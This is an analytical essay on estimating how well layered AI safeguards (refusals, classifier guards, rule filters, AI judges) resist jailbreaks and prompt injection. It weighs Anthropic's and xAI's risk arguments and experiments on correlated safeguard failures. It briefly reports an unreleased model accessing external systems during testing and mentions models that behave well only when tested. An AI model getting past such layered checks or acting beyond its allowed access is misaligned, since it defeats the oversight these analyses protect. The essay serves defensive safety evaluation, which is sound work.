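These layers depend on one another. Anthropic planned to update the real-time classifiers with data from the slower classifiers and from the response process. If a new kind of attack escapes the slower classifiers, Anthropic may never learn of it, and so won't retrain the real-time classifiers to stop it. By February 2026, Anthropic had also put less emphasis on the slower classifiers because it hadn't found their results actionable enough, so an analyst who had multiplied four failure probabilities in 2024 would have had to redo the calculation.

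A good argument for judging the safeguards as a whole is that results from attacks on the complete product already include any dependence between the layers, so the developer doesn't need a beta factor. In the running example, a red team that got 38 of 1,000 attempts past both the refusal and the guard would have measured a joint failure probability of 0.038 directly. But that figure applies only to that combination of layers and that set of attempts. It doesn't show how much the refusal contributed, so the developer can't use it to predict what would happen if the guard were down for a day or if one customer were exempt from it.

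### Anthropic's argument about jailbreaks

The February *Risk Report* is the most detailed public example of a company judging its safeguards as a whole. Its argument about known chemical and biological weapons runs roughly as follows:

1. Less capable models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, add little risk even if an attacker has full access to them.
2. With more capable models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, the main danger is a non-expert who spends months trying to make a biological weapon. That person would probably need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months.
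3. The person therefore needs a "highly effective" universal jailbreak, one that leaves the quality of the answers intact.
4. Refusals won't stop this person. Many such jailbreaks are public, and they get past the refusals of most current models that have no classifier guards.
5. Classifier guards have stopped the public jailbreaks. Since introducing upgraded guards in May 2025, Anthropic hasn't learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak that defeats them.
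6. Paid testers have found jailbreaks privately. Anthropic had repaired all but the most recent, and most of them seemed to degrade the model's answers.
7. The other ways of getting sustained help are less likely to succeed.
8. Anthropic's models therefore add a risk that is "very low but not negligible".

In the fourth step, Anthropic gives the refusal essentially no credit against the attacker it worries about most. A strict engineer would agree with that, but Anthropic then relies on another learned safeguard, the guard. The engineer would object that the guard is also a network whose failures nobody can list. Anthropic answers that many people have tried to find those failures and that it fixes the ones they report.

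Much of what follows depends on the second step. Anthropic admits that a non-expert might get a detailed plan in one session and then carry it out without further help. It thinks sustained help is far more useful to someone with months to spend, but says it can't be confident of this. If short conversations are enough, it still expects the safeguards to reduce the risk, but is less certain by how much.

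#### How much a clean search proves

The fifth step depends on Anthropic noticing a jailbreak if one exists. The company counts a jailbreak as publicly known if an internet search for a term like "jailbreak" would readily turn it up, so its search for public ones is probably quite reliable. It also pays contractors to look in private areas of the internet. They found no universal jailbreaks there either, but Anthropic concedes that they may not have gained access to the right places.

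The evidence for step five is fairly strong for public jailbreaks but weak for private ones. Suppose Anthropic thought, before searching, that there was a 50% chance that a universal jailbreak was in circulation. If its search would find a public one 95% of the time, finding nothing cuts that chance to about 5%. If its search would find a private one only 30% of the time, finding nothing cuts the chance to about 41%.

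For private jailbreaks, Anthropic relies more on its bug bounty, which pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and attracted more than 100 active participants a month on average. Participants try to get answers to eight harmful biology questions. The bounty works only if people who find a jailbreak would rather report it than use or sell it, so Anthropic watches for signs that buyers pay more.

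Anthropic has also built an automated system for finding jailbreaks, with the goal of matching or exceeding everything the bounty's participants found collectively. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the system met this goal in October 2026, after a comparison with bounties on the company's biological weapons classifiers. The better a search is at finding jailbreaks, the more convincing it is when it finds none. But attackers may be able to build similar systems, which would make the bounty's past results a weaker guide to what attackers will find.

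"Highly effective" is also a matter of degree. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic applied the phrase to techniques that extract detailed, accurate information for most questions in a domain. Anthropic acknowledged in a later post that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Two companies could therefore both report finding no serious jailbreak and mean different things by it.

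#### The routes that Anthropic considers less likely

The February report lists seven other ways to get sustained help. An attacker might find a private jailbreak, buy one, or exploit a customer's exemption from the classifiers. Someone might steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, and either use them privately or spread a copy without safeguards. An attacker might also ask harmless-looking questions whose answers are dangerous when combined. Anthropic removed the remaining one from the public version.

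Anthropic gives reasons why the routes it describes are unlikely or very difficult. For a jailbreak bought on the black market, for example, the seller would have to find buyers who won't report it for the bounty, the attacker would have to be one of them, and the purchase could be detected. These arguments are sensible, but even if each route is unlikely to work, the chance that at least one does can be fairly high. If each of the seven routes had a 2% chance of working for some attacker in a given year, and the chances were independent, there would be a 13% chance that at least one worked. Anthropic considers the routes one at a time and doesn't publish a combined estimate.

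#### One day in five to ten

The argument contains one number about the safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. In February 2026, it wrote that it knew of no such days in more than six months. Engineers would call this share of days the barrier's unavailability, the share of time it is out of service.

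How much protection the forecast implies depends on how long an attacker needs the jailbreak to work. The project in the effort model takes 20 days with an unprotected assistant and 90 days without one. If jailbreaks work on one day in ten and those days are scattered, the attacker needs about 200 days to get 20 days of help and would do better without the assistant, so the forecast implies almost complete protection. But it implies almost none against someone who needs only one session, who has a 96% chance of finding a working day within a month if each day is independent of the others.

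How the days are distributed also matters. One day in ten is about 36 days a year, which could mean 36 separate days or a single five-week stretch, long enough for an attacker to finish the whole 20-day project. A safety case should therefore report how long each jailbreak lasted as well as the average. Anthropic's evidence was less reassuring on this point, because the privately found jailbreaks took longer to repair than the company had hoped.

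Anthropic also expected that the guards themselves would rarely be down. That looks too optimistic after the eleven-month gap described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### xAI's one-in-twenty threshold

For a time, xAI published a numerical threshold. Under its framework of 30 December 2025, it accepted a system for deployment if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark developed with SecureBio (xAI, 2025). If refusals received full credit in a safety case, refusals at that threshold would count as a twentyfold reduction in risk.

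The framework's second threshold, for dishonesty, required a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they know when pressured. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) that MASK has very little to do with the risk of catastrophe.

One weakness of the one-in-twenty threshold is that xAI didn't specify whether the restricted queries included jailbreaks. This matters because, going by OpenAI's results, GPT-5.6 Sol would have missed the threshold narrowly on the general set of severe biological requests and by a wide margin on the jailbreak prompts.

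An average can also hide a complete failure on one topic. xAI had identified several critical steps towards a weapon, including getting around controls on the supply of materials. If 8 of the benchmark's 200 restricted queries concerned that step, a model that answered all eight and refused the rest would score 4% and pass.

A model whose true rate is above 5% could also pass by chance. If the benchmark had 200 queries, a model could answer nine and pass with a score of 4.5%, but xAI could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 5% only if the model answered no more than four. The framework didn't mention a confidence level or the size of the benchmark.

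xAI also did not explain why a rate of one in twenty would keep harm to an acceptable level. If each request had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who needed 40 answers would have to make about 800 requests. The remaining risk depends on parts of the system that the threshold doesn't measure. Making 800 requests could be a serious obstacle if the company banned people after a few dozen refusals, but a minor one for someone with a script and a supply of new accounts.

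Even so, a public number has advantages. An employee, a regulator or a rival can point out that a company has missed it, whereas nobody can show that a company has failed to reach an "overall judgment". Setting the number in advance also makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing test, when launch is close and the people deciding want to go ahead. xAI's figure would be a reasonable minimum standard. A model that answers more than one in twenty plainly dangerous questions probably isn't ready for release, and a model that meets the standard must also withstand people who disguise their questions.

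xAI left itself some room even under the old text, which allowed that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. The June 2026 framework then dropped the threshold altogether, along with the one for dishonesty. xAI now promises to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, compare the result with risk tiers and add safety margins, but it publishes no values for the tiers or the margins. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

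Much of the new wording follows the EU Code, which xAI cites. The Code didn't oblige xAI to remove the figure, since it allows quantitative estimates and calls for measurable risk tiers. xAI may still apply the old threshold internally, and its new approach could well be better, because it accounts for expert red teaming and the reliability of each test. But outsiders have much less to check it against. They can see the change only because xAI once published a number.

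### Whether outsiders can check a judgement

Words like "very low" leave readers to supply their own numbers. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). An official estimate in 1951 called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Anthropic says on its policy page that its risk reports "quantify risk", but the February verdict on chemical and biological weapons is "very low but not negligible". One reader might take that to mean one in a thousand per year, and another might take it to mean one in a million.

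Verbal estimates don't avoid the problem of dependence either. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment, meaning dangerous goals or behaviour that the developers didn't intend. It says that experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests each make this "unlikely", and that experiments with deliberately harmful training and a review of how Anthropic trained these models each make it "somewhat unlikely". These four grounds can together justify "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent, but they justify much less if a single problem, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, could undermine several of them.

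Independent reviewers can test this kind of reasoning even when it contains no figures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did so for another part of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. METR had significant objections to the rigour of the argument and to how Anthropic interpreted its test results. For the review, Anthropic gave METR non-public material that most readers of a risk report don't have.

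Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), also writing for METR, agreed as a best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk from misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on safeguards or alignment training. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions.

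That distinction also matters for refusals. In the first step of its argument about jailbreaks, Anthropic relies on the limited capability of its weaker models, and a safety case of that kind needs no credit for refusals. As models improve, the argument has to depend more on the safeguards, and a company that has never estimated how much they reduce risk will have to start when the stakes are highest.

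A company's judgement can also lead it to stop. eWeek reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's policy allows it to pause whenever it sees fit. But the policy doesn't set a safeguard failure rate that would have required this pause, so outsiders have no published figure for judging when the pause should end.

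## Do the layers fail together?

In the running example, the refusal and the classifier guard fail together on 0.5% of attempts if their failures are independent, and on 5% if they are fully coupled. The corrections between these extremes rest on judgement or on figures from other industries. Several experiments have measured dependence directly, first between ordinary computer programs and more recently between AI safeguards.

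### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side and the system takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a majority will almost never be wrong at the same time. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310.

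Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The 27 programs in the experiment each had to pass 200 random tests to enter it. Knight and Leveson then ran them on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

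Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and even the worst got 99% of the inputs right. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if their failures were independent. Given the programs' individual failure rates, independent failures would be expected to produce less than one input, out of the million tested, on which three or more programs failed. There were 704 such inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

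Copying is unlikely to explain the shared faults, because they turned up at both universities. Some came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. For example, more than one student checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. In a questionnaire, the students also named much the same parts of the problem as hardest.

The experiment covered one short program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that a system with several versions may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence suggests, not that extra versions are useless. The same concern applies to multiplying 0.10 by 0.05.

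### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation in 1985. Two programs can have no contact and no common parts and still fail together, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their model to AI systems that write code and AI systems that check it. For two barriers, it becomes:

joint failure probability = (average of b) × (average of t) + covariance of b and t

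Here b is the chance that one barrier fails on a particular input, t is the chance that the other does, and the averages are over all the inputs that arrive. The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one barrier tend to be hard for the other. In the earlier example of plain and disguised requests, the covariance was 0.018, which is why the joint failure probability rose from 0.005 to 0.023.

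Training refusals and classifiers separately, as OpenAI does for biology, can remove some causes of joint failure, such as a gap in shared training data. But a well-disguised request may still be hard for any system that has to judge it by reading it.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 and showed that the covariance can also be negative. If designers deliberately use different methods, the inputs that are hard for one barrier may be easy for the other. Suppose half of all attempts rely on clever wording and half on a gap in the permissions. The refusal misses 19% of the wording attempts and 1% of the permissions attempts, while the permission check misses 1% of the wording attempts and 9% of the permissions attempts. Their average failure rates are still 10% and 5%, but they fail together on only 0.14% of attempts, less than a third of the 0.5% expected if their failures were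 independent. This is a good theoretical reason to pair a learned safeguard with a deterministic control, though it depends on attackers not combining clever wording with a permissions gap.

### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the interceptor specification to AI coding agents, varying the agent, the model and the programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On a million random inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times. If they failed independently, the expected number would be 115.

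The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them, which can be different. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' agents, so buying from a different supplier would not have reliably avoided it.

Redundancy still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote among three failed on 131. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, without which the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting helped less with the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs. According to Ghanem, a separate replication by Nogueira and colleagues found that voting among five programs gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the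 programs had failed independently.

These numbers don't carry over directly to AI safeguards. A vote needs most of the programs to be right, whereas a single barrier can stop an attempt on its own. The inputs were also random, rather than chosen to defeat several programs at once.

### Seven safeguards around an older chat model

Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, did use an attacker that looks for failures. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 that is fairly easy to jailbreak, and repeated the work on Llama 2, a model of the same size that refuses much more readily. The safeguards were:

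- two filters that look for statistically unusual text
- two probes that read the model's internal activity for signs of a harmful request
- a guard model, which is a classifier guard in the sense used here
- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- a method that runs several altered copies of a prompt and goes with the majority response.

Alotaibi and colleagues used an automated attacker that tried to obtain 100 harmful behaviours from the model and adapted its prompts to whichever safeguard was in place. They ran each attack three times and used another language model to judge whether the answers were harmful. They distinguished three meanings of "failing together" and measured each: whether the attacker can obtain the same behaviours past each safeguard, whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt, and how often an attack gets past all the safeguards combined.

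#### The same behaviours

They attacked each safeguard separately and recorded which of the 100 behaviours the attacker obtained. Across the fifteen pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model, the correlation between the two sets of results ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. On its own, this looks like strong evidence that the safeguards share a weakness.

But they also ran the attack repeatedly on the model with no safeguards, and those runs correlated with one another at 0.620 on average. Any two safeguards therefore correlated about as strongly as two runs on the unprotected model. The most correlated pair exceeded that average by only 0.026, which is less than the 0.094 by which the estimates behind the average varied.

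On Vicuna, most of the correlation reflects difficulty, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest. Some behaviours are easy to elicit and others are hard, whichever safeguards are in place. When Alotaibi and colleagues adjusted for how often the attacker obtained each behaviour without safeguards, the average correlation fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama 2, the same adjustment removed only 34%.

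This does not show that the safeguards are independent, because they failed on the same behaviours far more often than chance would produce. The experiment can't attribute these joint failures to how the safeguards work, but a safety case has to allow for them whatever their cause. Knowing that difficulty is a large part of the cause does help, because a developer can estimate failure rates separately for topics that are easy and hard to get out of the model, instead of multiplying averages across all topics.

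#### The same prompt

In a real product, each prompt meets every layer. Alotaibi and colleagues therefore took the 800 final prompts from their searches on Vicuna and tried each one against every safeguard. One filter and one probe had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked a single prompt. On its own, that number could be mistaken for evidence of a severe common-cause failure. The guard model blocked 786 of the 800 prompts, and four of the other six safeguards had almost no effect.

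The Llama 2 results show that a layer can block many prompts but add little protection. One probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway because the model would not have given a harmful answer. One of the text filters blocked only 295, but many of those would have worked. Credit should depend on how many otherwise successful attempts a layer stops, and a developer can find that out only by also running the blocked prompts on the model without the layer.

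#### The assembled stack

The last comparison is closest to what a safety case needs. Alotaibi and colleagues attacked the safeguards together and compared the result with a prediction based on attacks against each layer separately. The prediction counts a behaviour as obtainable only if the attacker had obtained it past every layer in those separate attacks.

| Model and stack | Success against the best single layer | Predicted success against the stack | Measured success against the stack |
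|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven layers | 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Vicuna, six layers without the guard | 0.647 | 0.473 | 0.573 |
| Llama 2, six layers without the guard | 0.053 | 0.013 | 0.063 |

On Vicuna, the guard model provided nearly all the protection, and adding the six other layers made no detectable difference. Without the guard, those six layers together were somewhat better than the best of them alone on Vicuna, but no better on Llama 2.

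The measured success rate was higher than predicted in all three cases, which Alotaibi and colleagues attribute to interaction between layers. Luck in the attacker's search could explain much of the difference. The attacker obtained about 74% of behaviours from unprotected Vicuna. With a correlation of 0.620 between runs, two runs would both succeed on only about 67% of behaviours, so even a pair of layers that did nothing would produce a gap of about 0.07. Alotaibi and colleagues found gaps of 0.067 to 0.087 for four pairs of layers. Under either explanation, a developer who combines results from separate attacks will probably understate the risk.

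Multiplying the six separate success rates on Vicuna does much worse, giving 0.14, about a quarter of the measured 0.573. This is mainly because the attacker faced the model's own refusals in all six tests, so the product counts those refusals six times. A developer who tests each guard in front of the full model and multiplies the results will make the same mistake. Starting from the unprotected model's 0.74 and applying each layer's proportional reduction gives about 0.64. This is quite close to the measured rate, but most of these layers stopped so few attacks that they are a poor test of independence.

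The full stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 8 for Vicuna alone. That is too many for a commercial product, so the 0.023 is weak evidence of how much protection layers could provide at a tolerable rate of false refusals.

#### A different attacker

Alotaibi and colleagues tested the guard model against two automated attackers. It cut the first attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%. The second attacker used a language model to write its prompts and tried about a thirtieth as many. With so few tries, it succeeded less often than the first attacker against every other safeguard, but it succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time.

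The change in credit is larger than those two figures suggest. The second attacker succeeded only 22% of the time against the unprotected model, and the guard reduced that to 19%. The same guard reduced the first attacker's success 25-fold. This comparison slightly understates the guard's effect, because searches against a safeguard started from the results of the undefended search and so had more effort behind them. Even so, a perfect measurement of the dependence between this guard and a refusal, made with the first attacker, would have given the wrong numbers for the second.

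These results come from small, old models and single-message attacks, and Alotaibi and colleagues don't claim that they hold for current commercial systems or for prompt injection. The method also needs failures to measure whether they coincide, so it stops working when safeguards are good. On Llama 2, the attacker never beat the full stack in 300 attempts.

#### Two versions of the same study

Yang compares his results with a version of this study that Alotaibi and colleagues have since replaced. That version reported correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 across fifteen pairs of safeguards and described the dependence as "architectural", because every safeguard wraps the same model. But the searches against different safeguards used the same random numbers, so when two safeguards had no effect on the search, their results matched because the attacker repeated the same search.

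The current version gives each search its own random numbers, adds the comparison with an unprotected model, and no longer treats the shared model as an established cause. In the earlier version, the attacker found no prompt that got through the six-layer stack, but in the current one it succeeded 57% of the time. Yang's measurements don't depend on either version, but his remark that they match the earlier correlations now means little.

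### Fixed rules and AI judges

Yang's tests are closer to the running example because they combine learned and deterministic layers. He used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as commands and file changes, and 560 of them were dangerous enough to block. The deterministic layer was the 174 text-matching rules described earlier. The learned layers were four language models acting as judges, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Each layer gave its own verdict on every action, so he could directly count the actions that two layers both missed.

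| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Both missed | Independence predicts | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 7 of 560 | 8 | 2.06 |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 29 of 560 | 6 | 1.32 |

The last column is Yang's measure of what a stack is worth. It gives the number of independent layers, each as good as the average layer in the stack, that would miss the same share of actions:

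equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. For the two judges in the table, g is 0.105. Together they missed 5.2%, which is about 0.105 to the power of 1.32, so the pair counts as 1.32 layers.

The measure equals 2 for any two independent layers. For two fully coupled layers, it equals 1 if they are equally good and slightly more if they aren't, so Yang reports the fully coupled value as a minimum alongside each result. In the running example, the refusal and the guard would count as 1.13 layers if they were fully coupled and 1.24 if their correlation were 0.5.

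Adding more judges helped little. Under a stricter count, which treats an action as missed if a judge refers it to a person, all four judges together were worth 1.65 layers. Combining judges from different companies was not much better than combining judges from the same one. Yang later tested a DeepSeek judge on two collections, where pairing it with OpenAI's judge was worth 1.26 layers. A developer who adds a second company's model as another layer and multiplies the two models' miss rates would therefore claim far too much credit.

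Yang also looked at what a new layer adds to a panel of three judges. On the stricter count, the rules caught between 17 and 28 of the actions that a panel had missed, depending on which judges were on it. A fourth judge caught between 0 and 13. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the panels had already stopped every additional dangerous action it caught, so the combined system was no safer.

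#### Why seven out of 560 does not prove independence

Seven joint misses are close to the predicted eight, but with so few misses, the true joint miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. The upper end is almost twice the rate that multiplication predicts. Yang had set limits in advance on how much dependence would still count as independence, and none of the four pairings of the rules with a judge met his main limit. Three of them had too little data to meet it even if the layers had shown no association. He concludes that he detected no dependence but did not establish independence.

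The rules also had an advantage on two of the three collections, because developers had tuned them on one and patched them after seeing failures on the other. On the third, which covers cloud services and similar systems, the rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions, the 52.9% reported earlier. Even if a layer with that miss rate fails independently of its partner, a safety case can credit it with only about a twofold reduction.

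Yang then tested the layers on another research team's collection of risky commands, which were hard for every layer. The rules and a judge were about halfway between independent and fully coupled, and most of their joint failures reflected shared difficulty. The judges were still more closely coupled to one another than to the rules, so this difference seems fairly robust, though its size depends heavily on which actions the layers check.

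The miss rate also depends on how referrals are counted. Judges could refer an action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it, and one judge did so for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if a reviewer stops those actions, and 9.8% if nobody reads the referrals and the actions go ahead. Changing how referrals were counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions, so a safety case that relies on referrals should show that someone reviews and acts on them.

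The most serious limit is that nobody was trying to beat the layers. An attacker who has read the rules can write an action that none of them matches, and then only has to fool the judge. Seven joint misses in 560 prepared actions may be a reasonable guide to an agent's accidental mistakes, but an attacker could start from those seven and look for more.

### Attacks that only one layer catches

The attacks in *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) came from people trying to win Gandalf, an online game from the company Lakera in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. In a randomised version that ran in October and November 2024, about 15,000 players sent some 280,000 prompts to three OpenAI models. Separate levels used different defences: a fixed rule that blocks certain words, a language model that checks the conversation, and a detailed instruction to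 protect the password. The final level combined all three.

Pfister and colleagues took the last prompt from each session and tried it against each of the three defences. Only 14.5% of these attacks were blocked by all three, and each defence caught some that both of the others missed. The level that combined the defences was also much harder to beat. Everyone who reached it had already beaten the three defences separately, but only 2.9% to 6.4% of them got through, depending on the chatbot's task.

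This is good evidence against full coupling, but it doesn't establish independence. If three independent layers each blocked about half of the attacks, roughly one attack in seven would fail against all three, but many sets of dependent layers with different block rates would give the same result. The resubmitted prompts also favoured the defences, because a player had written each one to beat a particular level and couldn't adapt it to the others. Players could adapt on the combined level, but some of those who failed may just have lost interest. A password is worth nothing to them outside the game, whereas someone who wants a company's customer database may keep going.

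The game also suggests that layers help because a blocked attempt gives the defender information, even if a later attempt would have worked. Pfister and colleagues estimated that ending a session once the combined defence had blocked three prompts would have stopped 75% of the attacks that got past all three defences, because the attacker had usually been blocked on earlier attempts. A joint failure probability for a single attempt leaves this out, so it can understate how well a stack works against someone who needs several tries. The 75% estimate assumes that the attacker can't open another session.

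### The measurement that would settle it

Nobody has published the experiment that would answer the question for a current product. It would be an adaptive attack on a production system with its refusals, classifier guards and deterministic controls all in place, followed by the same attack with one layer removed. Attackers would need time to adapt to each arrangement. The credit for a refusal could then be calculated directly:

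credit for the refusal = success rate without the refusal / success rate with it

If attackers succeeded in 20 of 1,000 attempts without the refusal and 5 of 1,000 with it, the refusal would deserve credit for a fourfold reduction. If the numbers were 20 and 19, it would deserve almost none.

The work on Vicuna suggests that testers should repeat each attack to measure how much the results vary by chance, use at least two very different attackers, and run blocked prompts on the unprotected model to see which would have worked. They should also report how many harmless requests the system refuses. The deterministic layer should also check something other than wording, such as the recipient's address, since Yang tested only rules that match text.

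A strong system may allow too few successful attacks to compare. For the company whose AI agent handles email, testers could give the attackers an address that is already on the approved list. Every attempt would then pass the permission check, as it would for an attacker who had found a gap, and the testers could see how often the model refused. This measures the chance that the refusal fails given that the check has failed, which determines how much credit the refusal deserves.

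An experiment like this needs the developer's cooperation, because outsiders can't switch off layers in someone else's product. It is realistic to ask for this, since OpenAI has already given AISI model variants without some of their guardrails, and SecureBio has tested OpenAI's models with the classifiers turned off. If the refusal failed on nearly every attempt that passed the check, the developer should give the refusal no credit. If it failed about as often as it does on other attempts by equally determined attackers, the developer could justifiably multiply the two failure probabilities for that pair of barriers.

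## Does a measured failure rate predict what an attacker achieves?

In the running example, the failure rates of 0.10 for the refusal and 0.05 for the guard apply to single prompts. A safety case needs to estimate how many harmful projects succeed. An attacker can make many attempts, but needs several answers and then has to put them to use. Multiplying the single-prompt rates may therefore give the wrong estimate, even if they are measured perfectly.

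### Four rates that share a name

Developers and testers use "failure rate" or "attack success rate" for at least four quantities:

- **Per prompt:** the share of individual prompts that produce a harmful answer.
- **Per request:** the share of harmful questions that someone eventually gets answered after many tries.
- **Per attacker:** the share of people who get all the answers they need.
- **Per project:** the share of harmful projects that end in actual harm.

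Suppose a test finds a failure rate of 5% per prompt, and an attacker needs eight answers and tries 20 times for each. How many answers the attacker gets depends on what causes the failures.

| What lies behind the 5% | Per request, after 20 tries | Per attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Every try has a fresh 5% chance | 64% | 3% |
| 5% of requests always get through and the rest never do | 5% | almost 0 |
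| 10% of requests get through on half of all tries and the rest never do | 10% | almost 0 |
| 5% of attackers have a method that always works and the rest always fail | 5% | 5% |

The 64% is 1 − 0.95²⁰, and the 3% is 0.64⁸. If the tries are independent and the attacker makes 100 for each answer, they get all eight answers 95% of the time. A developer can tell these cases apart by sending each test prompt many times and reporting results separately for each tester.

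For the company whose AI agent handles email, the relevant attack is prompt injection. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of injections hidden in outside content in an automated test, up from 96.23%. If each message had the same independent chance of success, an outsider would have a 50% chance of at least one success after 18 messages at the old rate and after about 330 at the new one. The company is much more likely to notice 330 hostile messages than 18. But if the remaining failures all come from one kind of message, an outsider who has found that kind needs to send only one message.

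How much a successful jailbreak helps an attacker's project also varies, because some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but only 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. The best universal jailbreak in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) barely lowered performance. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. A developer therefore can't reduce its risk estimate by a standard amount to account for degraded answers.

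### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's tests of its early classifier guards show how far a measured failure rate can be from an attacker's success rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that the guards cut the success rate of a fixed set of machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic also invited 405 people to attack an early version. They spent more than 3,000 hours in total, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

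Anthropic then held a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past the safeguards on the first question, and four of them answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

These guards failed on 4.4% of prompts in one test. In another test, which used a slightly different version, four people defeated them completely, or 1.2% of those who had already beaten them once. Neither figure could have been worked out from the other. The four are a smaller share of everyone who tried, but any of them could have posted a working method for the rest to use.

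The challenge also shows that a universal jailbreak takes work to apply. Even people who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours to answer the last one. Participants got feedback from an automatic grader, which a real attacker wouldn't have, so in this respect the challenge was easier than a real attack.

An earlier Anthropic system had withstood thousands of hours of attack without a known universal jailbreak. When Anthropic later tested it on a collection of successful attacks from the company's bounty, it blocked 93.1% of them. A failure rate of about 7% per prompt was therefore compatible with having no known universal jailbreak.

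### Many attackers against several layers

The multiplication rule gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks what happens when AI lets attackers make a very large number of attempts, each different from the others. The basic formula is:

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If an attacker faces ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets past all ten is about 0.1%. Keeping the chance of a breach at that level against a million attempts takes only 25 such defences.

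That encouraging result depends on all 25 layers failing independently. Yang's four AI judges were equivalent to only 1.65 independent layers by his stricter count, so a developer would struggle to build 25 independent layers from learned safeguards.

Lohn also considers attackers who learn. Each defence holds until the attacker finds a way past it, and then stays broken for that attacker. The average number of failed attempts needed is:

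failed attempts = n(1 − p) / p

When the defences differ, the number of failed attempts is the sum of their (1 − p)/p terms. For the three barriers in the running example, this is 9 + 19 + 99, or 127. An attacker who learned nothing would need about 20,000 attempts. The figure of 127 assumes that attackers can tell which barrier stopped them. A developer can make that harder by giving the same response to every blocked request.

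The defender's best chance of stopping such attackers is to detect them during their failed attempts. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers who don't share their methods face 15 defences. Each defence fails 5% of the time, and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of exposing the attacker. Lohn puts the chance of at least one undetected breach below 5%.

This is much too low, because the calculation assumes that every attacker needs the average number of failed attempts, 285. Some will be lucky and need far fewer, and among 100,000 attackers the lucky ones decide the outcome. For a single defence with detection chance d, the chance of getting past it undetected is:

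p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)) = 0.05 / 0.0975 ≈ 0.51

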